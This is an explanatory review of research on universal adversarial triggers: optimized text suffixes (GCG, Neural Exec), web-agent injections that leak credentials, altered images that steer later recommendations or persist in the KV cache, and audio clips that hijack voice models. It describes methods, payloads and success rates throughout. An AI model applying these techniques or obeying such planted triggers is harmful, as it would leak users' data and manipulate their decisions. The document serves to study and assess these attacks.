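Some models classify whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar". Researchers put a single word in front of the second sentence, and accuracy on pairs where the right answer was entailment fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. The word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions.

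This trigger works because of a flaw in the training data, where "nobody" is more strongly associated with contradiction than any other word. Wallace and colleagues confirmed this by skipping the search and using the words with the strongest associations as triggers. The word "no", chosen this way, cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%. The models had learned a shortcut that ignores the other sentence, so a trigger that exploits it works whatever that sentence is. The attack mostly failed on contradiction pairs, where the best trigger words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. The researchers suspect that the models recognize entailment by the words the two sentences share, and no fixed word can increase that overlap for every pair.

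The second kind of model answers questions by marking a passage in a paragraph. The attacker placed a trigger at the start of the paragraph, consisting of the desired answer surrounded by optimized words. The model under attack gave exactly the planted answer to 31.6% of unseen "why" questions and to between 44% and 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The paper's abstract reports 72% for "why" questions, but that figure comes from a different model and a shortened trigger, which the researchers found by deleting words and querying that model.

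Wallace and colleagues ran two further tests on the same task that anticipated later work. In the first, they replaced the planted answer and kept the trigger's other words. The triggers still succeeded on 41% to 49% of questions, so the payload could already be changed separately from the rest of the trigger. In the second, they cut every question down to its question word, and the success rate rose to 96% for "why" and 100% for the other three types. The triggers evidently exploited the type of question, and the rest of the question sometimes made them fail.

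The third model was GPT-2, a text generator that continues its input. With a six-token trigger in front of the input, 98 of 100 samples were offensive or about race, and 63 were explicitly racist. The trigger worked about as well when the researchers optimized it without the users' text. But GPT-2 had no refusal training and no instructions to disobey, so the experiment shows that a fixed text can steer a model's output but provides little evidence about whether it can override such training or instructions.

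### How gradients guide a search over words

Chatbots do have such training. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked it with a suffix that a user adds to a harmful request. Most later work on text triggers builds on their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

Zou and colleagues looked for a suffix that would make the model begin its response by agreeing to the request and repeating it. They expected that a model that had begun this way would usually go on to answer. A complete harmful answer would have been a poor target, because a model could comply in many other wordings and the suffix would fit only one request. Targeting only the first word, "Sure", would have been too loose, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word more likely.

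The search itself is hard because tokens are discrete. Suppose a trigger has ten tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000. There are then about 500,000 ways to change a single token, far too many to run through the model at every step. The gradient gives a cheap estimate for all of them at once:

L(after) ≈ L(before) + (e_v − e_x) · ∇L

Here e_x is the list of numbers that represents the current token inside the model, e_v is the list for a possible replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at that position. The estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. So the search uses the estimate to draw up a shortlist, runs the model on a sample from it, and keeps the replacement with the lowest actual loss. For example, if the current loss is 2.0, the gradient might predict a loss of 1.2 for one replacement and 1.5 for another. If the actual losses are 1.9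 and 1.4, the search keeps the second replacement and repeats the process.

To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues summed the gradients and losses for several requests. They began with one request and added another each time the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones. They built suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on 100 others, using two small open models from 2023. One suffix succeeded on 98% of the unseen requests to Vicuna-7B, and another succeeded on 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The rates on the 25 requests used for building were 100% and 88%, so there was little overfitting.

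An older search method, AutoPrompt, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2. It picks one position in advance and considers replacements only there, while GCG compares replacements at all positions. A researcher who had tried only AutoPrompt could have concluded that Llama-2 resisted universal suffixes fairly well. Any low success rate may reflect a weak search rather than a robust model.

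On Llama-2, suffixes that GCG tailored to single requests succeeded 56% of the time, while the shared suffix succeeded 84% of the time on requests it had not been optimized for. The best possible tailored suffix should do at least as well as the best shared one, but a search finds only the best suffix it comes across. Optimizing over many requests at once may have steered the search away from dead ends, though the two experiments also used different sets of requests.

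These tests varied the request but kept the chat format the same and always put the suffix directly after the request. Some suffixes generalize better than others for reasons internal to the model, but even a perfect score would show only that one text works with many requests in one kind of setting.

### Triggers that carry any payload

A jailbreak suffix works in favor of the user's request, whereas an injected trigger has to defeat it from the middle of a document.

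Pasquini and colleagues designed each Neural Exec trigger to work in prompts it had never seen. They took payloads from a collection of about 50,000 instructions, gave each one to the model by itself, and recorded the answer. They placed the payload between the two halves of the trigger, put the result at a random point in some harmless text, and inserted that text into a prompt for an unrelated task. The search adjusted the trigger to make the recorded answer as probable as possible. To vary the prompts, they wrote a generator that combines tasks, such as translation or question answering, with different kinds of text, for about a million possible prompts.

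On 100 unseen pairs of prompt and payload, the triggers for four open models succeeded 91% of the time on average. They were at least twice as effective as the best of 12 handwritten triggers. Another language model judged the answers, counting an attack as successful if the payload replaced the original task (a "perfect execution") or if the model did both (a "partial execution"). A partial execution is still a serious failure if the payload sends somebody's data to a stranger, but it doesn't mean the trigger has overridden the prompt.

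Liang and colleagues took ordinary instruction data and inserted a payload with its trigger at a random point in each user message. The payload was the exact text the model should output, which could be a wrong or irrelevant answer in the right format, or the answer to a different question. On unseen cases, the output matched the payload exactly 67.8% of the time for Qwen-2 7B and 54.1% for Llama-3.1 8B. A handwritten order to ignore all other instructions and output the text worked about 12% of the time on either model.

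That 12% overstates how well the handwritten order works in general. On Qwen-2, all of its exact matches came from prompts that asked for JSON, a structured data format, where it succeeded 23.4% of the time. A model may readily copy an answer supplied in the requested format. On prompts that asked for plain text, the handwritten order never produced an exact match, while the optimized trigger did in 63.1% of cases.

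When Liang and colleagues scored each output for its similarity to the target, most scores were close to either 0 or 1, so the trigger usually either worked completely or had no effect. In some near misses, the model reproduced the payload but kept copying, including the trigger itself and the user's text after it. In another, it corrected the payload's capitalization. The trigger's position mattered a little. A trigger near the end of the user's message had an exact-match rate about ten percentage points higher than one at the beginning.

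Nobody has scored the two sets of triggers by the same rule on the same prompts, so the rates of 91% against 54% and 68% don't show that Neural Exec is the stronger attack. Counting outputs with a nearly identical beginning would by itself raise the rate for Llama-3.1 to 70.6%. Pasquini and colleagues' judge was even more lenient and accepted any reasonable execution of the payload, in any wording.

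### Why the choice of training prompts matters

*Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler attack. The attacker appends the same suffix to every user's message to make the model always return the same sentence, such as a false security warning with a link. The attack succeeds only if the response matches that sentence exactly.

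In their preliminary tests, suffixes built for one message rarely worked on others. They tried each of 50 such suffixes on 1,000 other messages, and the average success rate was 0.6%. A handwritten order to ignore the message and print the false warning worked 6.3% of the time. The same order worked 39.9% of the time when the sentence to print was a harmless remark about water, so the difficulty also depends on what the attacker wants the model to output.

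A suffix can overfit to its training messages. When those messages all had similar meanings, such as variations on a request for health advice, a suffix could succeed on every one of them and still succeed on only 5% of a varied test set. Huang and colleagues therefore chose diverse training messages, repeatedly adding the one least similar to those they already had. Like Zou and colleagues, they started the search with one message and added the others gradually, which also saves computation. A few varied messages may therefore be more useful for finding a universal trigger than many similar ones.

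### A trigger in a web page

An agent that browses the web is a more realistic target, because it reads pages written by strangers and then acts on them. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, attacked an agent running on the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The agent's software turns each page into a text outline and combines it with the user's goal and a list of possible actions. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a particular link, and the software carries it out.

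In one experiment, Johnson and colleagues kept the web page the same and changed the goal. For each of five real websites, they optimized a trigger over 25 goals and tested it on 200 new ones. The agent took the attacker's action at least 83% of the time on every site. The researchers counted any reply that made the software take that action, even if the model used a different kind of quotation mark. This is more lenient than requiring an exact match, but it is suitable because the attacker cares only about what the agent does.

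Another experiment tested whether a trigger would work on new web pages. The trigger appeared in a pop-up window, as if a malicious browser extension had put it there, and was meant to make the agent send the user's name and password to a third party. The agent leaked both credentials on seven of the eight login pages the researchers used to build the trigger. On 11 new login pages, it leaked both on three and at least one on six. With so few pages, the rate of leaking both is uncertain, and the 95% Wilson interval for three out of 11 runs from about 10% to 57%.

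Johnson and colleagues also examined the failed attacks. When the user's goal matched exactly one action on the page, such as following the company on Twitter, the agent tended to do as the user asked. In other failures, the model started by reasoning about the goal, which the agent's prompt had suggested it might do, and never produced the attacker's action. According to the researchers, both kinds of failure happened because the context had already made a different opening to the response very probable.

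Suppose a trigger multiplies the odds of the attacker's first token by 150 in every context. If the odds were 1 to 50, they become 3 to 1, and the model will probably choose that token. If the context had already pushed the odds down to 1 to 1,000, they become 0.15 to 1, and the attack will probably fail. Real triggers may not have such a constant effect, but even one that did would succeed in some contexts and fail in others, mostly where the user had been most specific.

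### Text that people can read

Most optimized triggers look like gibberish, with fragments of code, broken words and stray punctuation. This happens because the loss used in the search rewards any text that makes the wanted output more probable, whether or not it is readable.

Some universal triggers are readable, at least for some purposes. The trigger "nobody" is an ordinary word. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that are effective against text classifiers and look natural to people, and warns that this makes such attacks harder to detect. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) applied the idea to newer models by appending an irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems. That attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve than making a model carry out a chosen instruction.

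For prompt injection, the evidence is more mixed. Plain orders to ignore everything else did badly in all the comparisons above. When Pasquini and colleagues started their search from a handwritten order instead of random tokens, the resulting text kept some recognizable phrasing but was slightly less effective on the target model.

Pasquini and colleagues then looked for elements that recurred across their triggers. Many triggers began with closing brackets or the marker that ends a code comment, and many ended with an opening bracket or comment marker. The researchers interpret the closing marks at the start as a way to close off the text before the trigger. Many triggers also contained rough imitations of the tag that introduces an instruction in the model's chat format, even though the search was not allowed to use the exact tag. This fits the finding that models recognize roles partly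 by style. The researchers then used these elements to write a trigger by hand, and it performed about as well as the optimized ones on two of the models. So an attacker may not need gradients once someone has published these elements, although text full of brackets and imitation tags would still look odd on a web page.

### When the attacker writes the start of the answer

GCG is designed to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. Some attackers can write that beginning themselves, which is called prefilling. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, support prefilling by design.

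The product formula for the probability of an answer shows what the attacker gains. If the attacker supplies the first k tokens y₁ … yₖ, the model only has to continue, and the relevant probability is

p(yₖ₊₁ … yₘ | X, y₁ … yₖ)

The factors for the first k tokens drop out. These are the factors that refusal training has made small and that a GCG suffix has to raise.

One fixed text got a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to comply with very different harmful requests. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, published by the research organization FAR.AI on November 9, 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With the same short opening in place each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. That figure is a maximum, not an average, but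 the effect appeared in every threat domain they tested.

The result doesn't carry over to ordinary prompt injection. Someone who plants text in a web page controls part of what the model reads, but the application controls any text prefilled at the start of the answer. The attacker therefore has to make the model produce the opening itself, which is what the optimized triggers try to do. Prefilling is mainly available to people who run the model themselves or use a service that allows it. As *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out, developers cannot patch copies already in circulation, so a shared string can keep working indefinitely.

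### How new were the unseen prompts?

The studies that optimized triggers all tested them on contexts not used in the optimization, but those contexts varied widely in how much they differed from the ones that were used.

| Study | What stayed fixed | What varied | Where the test contexts came from | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, question answering | Trigger, planted answer, type of question | Question and paragraph | Same collection of questions | 32–48%, exact match |
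| Zou and colleagues | Suffix, its position, chat format | Harmful request | Same list of requests | 84% and 98% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Trigger | Task, surrounding text, payload | Same prompt generator | 91% on average, with partial executions |
| Liang and colleagues | Trigger | Task, position, payload | Same two instruction datasets | 54% and 68%, exact match |
| Johnson and colleagues, goals | Trigger, web page, target action | User's goal | New goals for the same page | At least 83% |
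| Johnson and colleagues, logins | Trigger, type of task | Web page | Other real login pages | 27% for both credentials, 55% for at least one |

In the first four rows, the test contexts came from the same source as the training contexts. Zou and colleagues have the weakest evidence, because only the request changed. The million prompts of Pasquini and colleagues are less varied than their number suggests, because a generator assembles them from a limited set of parts, so an unseen prompt can consist largely of parts seen in training. Liang and colleagues have the best evidence that one trigger can still work when the task, position and payload all change at once, though only for the kinds of prompt found in two instruction datasets.

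The login experiment is the only one in the table that tested its trigger on pages by different authors than the training pages, and it has the lowest rate of complete success. The change of authors may explain the low rate, but so may the small training set of only eight pages. The 5% result of Huang and colleagues shows how poorly a trigger can perform when its training contexts are too similar. Training the trigger again on a few hundred varied login pages, and testing it on the same 11, would help to separate the two explanations.

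## Can one image steer conversations its maker never saw?

One altered image can steer a language model through conversations that the image's maker never saw, and the model may answer normally until a particular topic comes up. In some experiments, an image in the user's first message changed a recommendation more than 25 turns later. These experiments used small, open models, and the attackers had access to the models' weights.

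### Why images are easier to optimize than text

Because pixel values can change in small steps, the gradient guides an attacker more accurately than it does in a search over tokens. An image also gives the attacker far more to adjust. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made the comparison for MiniGPT-4, an early model that accepts pictures and turns each one into 32 tokens. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three color values per pixel, each with 256 levels, so there are

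256^(3 × 224 × 224) ≈ 10^362,507

possible pictures. Thirty-two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10,000^32 = 10^128 combinations. Even if no value may move by more than 16 steps, up to 33^150,528, or about 10^228,579, pictures remain.

Nobody could search either space exhaustively, so the accuracy of the gradient probably matters more than these counts. When Qi and colleagues separately optimized an image and 32 text tokens for the same goal, the text search took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss. But they searched for text with AutoPrompt, which did much worse than GCG on Llama-2, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) used GCG and found that the difference depended on the goal. For jailbreaks, text succeeded 82% of the time and slightly altered images up to 92%. When the goal was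 to make the model output one exact sentence whatever the user asked, text succeeded 13.5% of the time and images up to 100%. With the text attack, the model usually wrote the sentence but then kept writing.

Uploaded images and earlier text both normally stay in the context until the conversation ends, so either can still affect an answer many turns later. A user would probably notice a string of broken code in their own message, but might gladly upload an attractive photograph that somebody had altered.

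### Early hijacks and jailbreaks

Bailey and colleagues kept one image and one unwanted behavior fixed and varied the user's message. They attacked LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images, with four aims:

- The model outputs a fixed sentence containing a link.
- The model copies the user's message into a command that emails it to the attacker.
- The model complies with harmful requests.
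- The model answers as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.

They tested the images on messages they had not used for optimization:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Fixed sentence | Leaked message | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
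| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

In the leak attack, one fixed image produces different outputs because the command contains a different message each time. For the false fact, the researchers optimized the image to make the model's token probabilities match those it gives after a written instruction to believe the fact. The model then drew its own inferences, naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower. This attack worked well only when the researchers could change the image a great deal, and they tested it on just 20 questions.

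The attack was also harder when the attacker controlled only a square patch of the image. A patch covering 7% of the pixels produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time if it always appeared in the same place. If its position varied at random, the patch had to cover about half the image to reach a similar rate, and recognizable text and objects appeared in it. Universal perturbations for classifiers also contain recognizable patterns that work in more than one position.

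Qi and colleagues optimized an image only to make 66 hateful sentences more probable, without using any harmful requests. They then paired it with 40 harmful instructions and judged ten answers to each by hand. With changes of at most 16/255, the image raised MiniGPT-4's rate of compliance from 26.2% to 61.5% for attacks on social groups, and from 50.1% to 80.0% for violence and crime, a subject the 66 sentences did not cover. The model was evidently poorly protected to begin with, since it complied with half of the requests about violence and crime when given an ordinary picture.

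This image generalized without the varied sample of contexts that the averaging formula suggests an attacker needs. This is probably because the attacker wanted a general tendency, which many different answers can satisfy. Wallace and colleagues had a similarly loose aim for the GPT-2 trigger they optimized without users' text. *Align is not Enough* (2025) continues this line of work by combining one image with one text suffix, which together are meant to work for any harmful request.

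An exact output does seem to require varied contexts. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, optimized images to make a model called Flamingo answer "unknown" to any question about them. An image built with one question succeeded on 22% of tests, and one built with ten succeeded on 62%. Further questions helped little. The researchers then made the sample harder instead of larger by solving

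min over δ, max over η of L(x + δ, t + η)

Here x is the picture, t is the list of numbers that represents the question inside the model, and L is the loss on the answer "unknown". The optimization chooses the change η to make the attack as difficult as possible and adjusts δ to counter it. The researchers then discarded η and tested the image with ordinary questions. The attack's success rate rose to 74%, ranging from 98% for questions about details of the picture to 34% for caption requests.

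### Images that work in only one picture

The universal perturbations for classifiers worked on most pictures, but those of Luo and colleagues almost never worked when both the question and the picture changed. In their attack the universal input is the whole altered picture, so an attacker using another photograph has to optimize again.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) built images meant to produce a chosen phrase for any question, then used a second network to convert each one into faint noise to add to ordinary photographs. In 6,615 comparisons, the noise changed the model's answer 66.4% of the time, although a stricter judge found a substantial change in only 46.6%. Some trace of the attacker's content appeared in 50 answers (0.756%), and the exact phrase appeared in two.

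The experiment doesn't contradict the success of images optimized directly for a phrase, because the second network may have lost most of the message. But it does show that a changed answer is poor evidence of control, since an image could make the model describe a dog incorrectly without making it advertise the attacker's product.

### Visual Memory Injection

In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein designed an image that can steer a model's answer late in a conversation. The attacker posts an altered photograph online, and a user downloads it and asks a model about it. If the user moves on to other subjects and then asks, for example, which stock to buy, the model recommends the attacker's choice. The attacker doesn't have to guess the user's first question, and the image doesn't force the same sentence into every answer,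 which would make most users suspicious at once.

The attacker looks for an altered image x̃, with no pixel value more than 8/255 from the original, that maximizes

log p(y₁ | t₁, x̃) + log p(y* | c⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊕ t*, x̃)

The opening question is t₁ and its normal answer is y₁. The target question is t*, the payload is y*, and c⁽ᵏ⁾ is the conversation before the target question.

The y₁ term in the formula is called the benign anchor. Suppose an image made the model answer the opening question with the payload 99% of the time. The normal answer would then have a probability of at most 0.01, and the anchor would contribute at most log 0.01 ≈ −4.6. If the image instead left the normal answer with a probability of 0.9, the anchor would contribute about −0.1. The anchor therefore favors images that have no visible effect at the start.

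Schlarmann and Hein also varied the conversation's length during optimization, which they call context-cycling. At first the target question comes directly after the opening exchange. The procedure then adds other exchanges between them one at a time, up to eight turns in all, and starts again. The formula never scores the answers to the questions in between. If the model answers those normally, the anchor's effect has spread beyond the one exchange the attacker optimized.

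The researchers attacked three open models with between eight and nine billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, its successor Qwen3-VL, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They used four payloads:

- buy GameStop stock
- vote for the National Freedom Party
- buy a Motorola Moto G56 phone
- buy an Apple iCar, a car that does not exist

The pictures for the stock and the party were 20 photographs of landmarks, and the user first asked where the place was. For the phone and the car, they were 20 everyday photographs, and the user first asked for a caption.

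### Results in longer conversations

The test conversations had up to 27 turns, and the model generated new answers throughout. One list of user questions included six that had appeared during optimization. Two other lists contained only new questions, one on unrelated everyday topics and one from a user planning a holiday. A conversation counted as a success only if the model gave the payload at the end without also recommending a competitor, and had not mentioned the payload in any earlier answer.

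The attack succeeded on some images for every model and every payload, including with the new questions and in conversations of more than 10,000 tokens. When the researchers reworded both the opening question and the target question, the success rate fell only slightly. The attack worked less well on Qwen3-VL than on Qwen2.5-VL. In one failed attack, Qwen3-VL's answer recommended an Apple iMac as a new car and then described it as a desktop computer. The models' answers often included made-up reasons for the advice, such as the iCar's safety features.

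Simpler versions of the method worked less well. An image optimized only for one question and one payload failed almost completely after the first turn, and the payload often appeared in unrelated answers. Adding the anchor removed much of this leakage but helped only in very short conversations. Placing a fixed eight-turn conversation before the target question made the attack work much better at all lengths, and varying the length of that conversation gave the best results. Four times as much optimization lowered success in the holiday conversation, a sign of overfitting.

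These tests are better evidence of how often the method produces a working image than of how many conversations one image can steer. The success rates are averages over 20 images, but each list supplies only one sequence of questions. Apart from rewordings and random variation in the answers, each image therefore faced only two entirely new conversations, at various lengths. An attacker can make several images, test them and publish the best, so even a moderate average success rate could be enough. To estimate how well the chosen image works, the attacker would need to test it again on conversations not used to choose it.

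The attacker also needs white-box access, though not necessarily to the exact model the victim uses. Images built on Qwen3-VL to make it recommend GameStop worked about as well on two versions that other developers had trained further, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. A company that adapts a public model and keeps its own version secret may therefore still be vulnerable. Transfer to unrelated models is much harder, and Bailey and colleagues' images never worked on one that wasn't used to build them.

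Each conversation in Schlarmann and Hein's tests contained only one image. Adding more images may weaken an attack, but in Luo and colleagues' experiments, adding two lowered success only from 74% to 70%. *LAMP* (2026) develops universal perturbations for models that accept several images, including when the attacker can't control how many images are altered or what order they appear in.

### Universal without being always active

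Visual Memory Injection separates two properties that are easy to confuse. An input can work in most conversations and still affect very few answers. For this attack, success in a context c means

S(x, c) = 1 if the model gives the payload when c ends with the target question, and a normal answer otherwise.

Under this definition, an image could meet the condition ∃x ∀c even if most users never saw the payload. In a successful 27-turn conversation, the payload appears in only one of the 27 answers, whereas Bailey and colleagues' fixed sentence had to appear in every answer. "Universal" describes the range of contexts in which an input does what its maker intended, and the maker may intend it to do nothing in most of them.

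The false-fact image was an early step in this direction. An instruction to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome doesn't change the answer to most questions, so an image that reproduced its effect perfectly would be just as selective. But Bailey and colleagues tested only questions about the tower, so they did not measure how the model answered other questions. Schlarmann and Hein checked every earlier answer for the payload.

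The range of questions that trigger the attack can be fairly narrow. One of the new lists includes a question about what to consider when buying a used car. In successful attacks with the iCar, the model answered that question without mentioning the iCar and recommended the car only when the user asked which new car to buy. The researchers tried only three rewordings of each target question, so it isn't clear how much the wording could change before the attack stopped working.

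Answers to unrelated questions were also sometimes odd. When a user asked about organizing an email inbox, one attacked model began by explaining that the picture could not be used for this. Four people reviewed a sample of answers to unrelated questions and judged 95.2% of them helpful, but the sample came only from successful attacks. Still, someone who tested such an image with a few unrelated questions would probably find nothing wrong.

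### After the image has left the context

Some systems drop old material from long conversations to save memory, and this may include the image. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after the image is dropped. As a model processes a conversation, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token in a KV cache, and later tokens use them in attention. If a system removes an image but keeps the cached numbers for the text after it, those numbers may still carry information from the image.

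When the researchers hid the image from the target question onward, the original attack's success rate fell to 0%. They then changed the objective so that the image was already hidden when the procedure scored the payload. On Qwen3-VL, the new images succeeded in about 80–90% of tests with the stock and party payloads, and 40–60% with the car and phone payloads. The two pairs of payloads used different photographs, so either the topics or the photographs could explain the gap. The rates were broadly similar when the researchers hid the image right after the first answer.

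To find where the influence remained, Dobre and colleagues kept the text of an attacked conversation and recomputed the cache with the unaltered image. The payload never appeared. They also combined text from a normal conversation with a cache computed from the altered image. When the full attack had worked, the payload still appeared 57% of the time for images optimized to be hidden at the target question, and 92% for those optimized to be hidden after the first answer. The earlier answers therefore did not need to contain any suspicious words. Recomputing the cache without the altered image removes the influence, but systems keep the cache to avoid recomputing it.

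Optimizing the images on longer conversations made their effect last longer. When the researchers allowed up to 12 exchanges between the opening and the target question, 85% of images still worked after 100 turns, compared with 50% when they allowed up to six. But they had made three versions of each image and kept the one that did best in these same tests, which probably inflates both figures. Averaged over all versions, the rates were 42% and 23%.

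The influence can pass through a summary. In another experiment, the model summarized the conversation, and the system kept only the system prompt and the summary, with its cached numbers. The payload appeared in 89% of conversations, or 70% if the image had been hidden since the first answer. A summary that mentioned the payload counted as a failure. These figures also come from the best of three versions. The researchers did not test systems that start from the text of the summary alone.

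Some agents also keep images in long-term memory and retrieve them in later conversations, which may begin long after the user first shared them. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) attacked five such memory systems with altered images. On average, the attacks steered the model toward the visual content the researchers had chosen in 61.6% of cases.

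## Can one sound clip override whatever the user says?

One altered recording can override most short requests that its maker never saw. Chen and colleagues attacked 13 audio-language models with such recordings, which succeeded in 79% to 96% of unseen contexts on average, depending on the misbehavior. Each of these attacks is tied to one particular recording. Other researchers have built sounds that work with almost any recording, but have tried them with only a few requests.

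### How a model receives sound and text together

In a discrete-token design, the codebook entries that stand for sounds work like extra words in the language model's vocabulary. In a continuous-feature design, a small network converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for text. Hybrid models do both.

The model's input may contain a recording and the user's typed or spoken request. An attacker who publishes a song or talks in an online meeting controls only the recording. The user may ask for a transcript, a summary or the name of the song, and may speak in any accent. Like someone who plants text in a web page, the attacker has to finish the recording before the user makes the request.

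Codebooks make such a recording harder to optimize. Suppose one feature of the sound has the value 0.30, and the codebook entries are 0 and 1. The model uses the nearest entry, 0. If the attacker raises the value to 0.35, the model still uses entry 0, so its output stays the same and the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues solve this by computing the gradient as if the model used a weighted mixture of entries. Raising the value to 0.35 then moves some weight to entry 1, and the gradient shows whether that would help the attack.

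### What AudioHijack optimizes

The obvious way to hijack a voice model is to mix a spoken command into the recording, but a listener would hear it, and some models don't follow spoken commands. AudioHijack, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead alters the recording so that the model's answer contains a text chosen by the attacker. The model may then act on that text as if the user had asked for it. The attacker minimizes

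(average loss on the chosen text) + α · (audible change) + β · max(κ − W, 0)

where α and β set the relative importance of the terms. The first term is an average over a sample of user requests, as in the attacks on text and images. In the last term, W is the recording's attention share while the model produces the chosen text, averaged over all its attention operations, and κ is the smallest share the attacker will accept. If κ were 0.10, a share of 0.04 would add a penalty of 0.06 times β, and any share above 0.10 would add none.

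The middle term keeps the change hard to notice. AudioHijack passes short stretches of the recording through filters that imitate the echo of a room, instead of adding noise. The resulting clips scored 3.16 on a computed scale of speech quality, compared with 2.23 for the better of two methods that add noise. But the researchers compared the AudioHijack clips with a version of the recording that already had an echo, so the score doesn't reflect the echo itself. They also didn't test the clips on human listeners, so it isn't clear how often people would notice something odd.

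### Results on 13 models

The models have between two and nine billion parameters. Three use discrete tokens, nine use continuous features and one uses both. Chen and colleagues tried to cause six kinds of misbehavior:

- claiming that the recording is empty or that the model can't hear it
- refusing an ordinary request
- stating a falsehood
- passing on a malicious link
- adopting a different persona, such as a pirate
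- misusing a tool, for example to email the user's calendar to a stranger

For each chosen text, the researchers altered a 15-second recording using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. The requests, some typed and some spoken, came from two existing collections of questions, so the test requests were probably similar in kind to those used to alter the recording.

The researchers measured success in two ways. The prompt injection success rate is the share of answers that contain the chosen text exactly. The behavior match success rate is the share of answers that show the intended misbehavior, according to the average verdict of three other language models. For tool misuse, the researchers calculated the behavior rate without judges, as

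(share of answers that call a tool) × (share of those calls with correct syntax) × (share of those that run with the right name and arguments)

The two rates can differ considerably. One attack was meant to make Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, read the user's calendar and then email it. The chosen text appeared in 89% of answers, but the behavior rate was only about 59% (0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96) because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Two other models sometimes stated the planted falsehood and then corrected it in the same answer.

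For the five kinds of misbehavior that don't involve tools, the chosen text appeared in 89% to 95% of answers on average, and the behavior rate was 84% to 94%. Only three of the models could use tools. Their average behavior rates included both the lowest overall, 79% for the calendar attack, and the highest, 96% for an unauthorized web search. Some clips also worked on commercial voice agents.

The clips did much worse on SpeechGPT, one of the discrete-token models. The chosen text appeared in only 23% to 57% of answers, and the behavior rate was 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in each of the other two discrete-token models. With fewer tokens, each one covers a wider range of sounds, so a slight change to the audio is less likely to change the token. This explanation is plausible, but the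 models also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test one model with different vocabulary sizes. Using a small vocabulary as a defense would also discard detail that the model needs to understand sound.

Success hardly depended on the length of the user's request, although it fell slightly for requests of more than 100 tokens, or about a paragraph. It varied more with spoken requests than with typed ones, which the researchers attributed to differences between speakers and recording conditions. Schlarmann and Hein's images still worked in some conversations of more than 10,000 tokens, but the sound-clip experiments included no conversations of comparable length.

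### Where the generality came from

To find out why the clips worked with unseen requests, Chen and colleagues built several versions for Voxtral-Mini. Clips optimized for a single pair of requests (one typed and one spoken) succeeded in 18% to 65% of unseen contexts, depending on the misbehavior. Clips optimized over many requests succeeded in more than 77%.

The attention term raised success rates by 11 to 33 percentage points for context-specific clips, but by only 1 to 14 points for clips optimized over many requests. Optimizing over varied requests apparently provides much of the same benefit. The clip's share of the model's attention also rose during optimization without the term, so clips that work in many contexts tend to gain attention even when they aren't optimized for it.

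Even the context-specific clips generalized better than one might expect from the work on text. The suffixes that Huang and colleagues built for one message almost never worked on others. The models and goals were different, so the results for sound and text aren't directly comparable, but a 15-second recording, like an image, gives an attacker far more to adjust than a short string of tokens.

An attack can work with fewer than 100 requests. With 20, the chosen text still appeared at least 81% of the time for every kind of misbehavior, and the behavior rate was at least 64%. With 50, both rates were above 85%. These results also come from Voxtral-Mini alone, and they depend on how well the attacker's sample represents what users ask.

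The behavior rate also depended on the length of the altered recording. It was at least 63% with 7.5 seconds of speech and at least 75% with 10 seconds. Longer recordings contain more sound samples for the attacker to change.

### When the altered part is a small part of the recording

In those experiments the attacker altered the whole recording. Chen and colleagues also tried altering only 15 seconds of recordings that lasted up to ten minutes. The target was Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and the aim was to make it claim that it could hear nothing:

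| Length of recording | Chosen text appeared | Misbehavior occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 97% |
| 3 minutes | 100% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 95% | 76% |
| 7 minutes | 82% | 73% |
| 9 minutes | 78% | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 66% | 58% |

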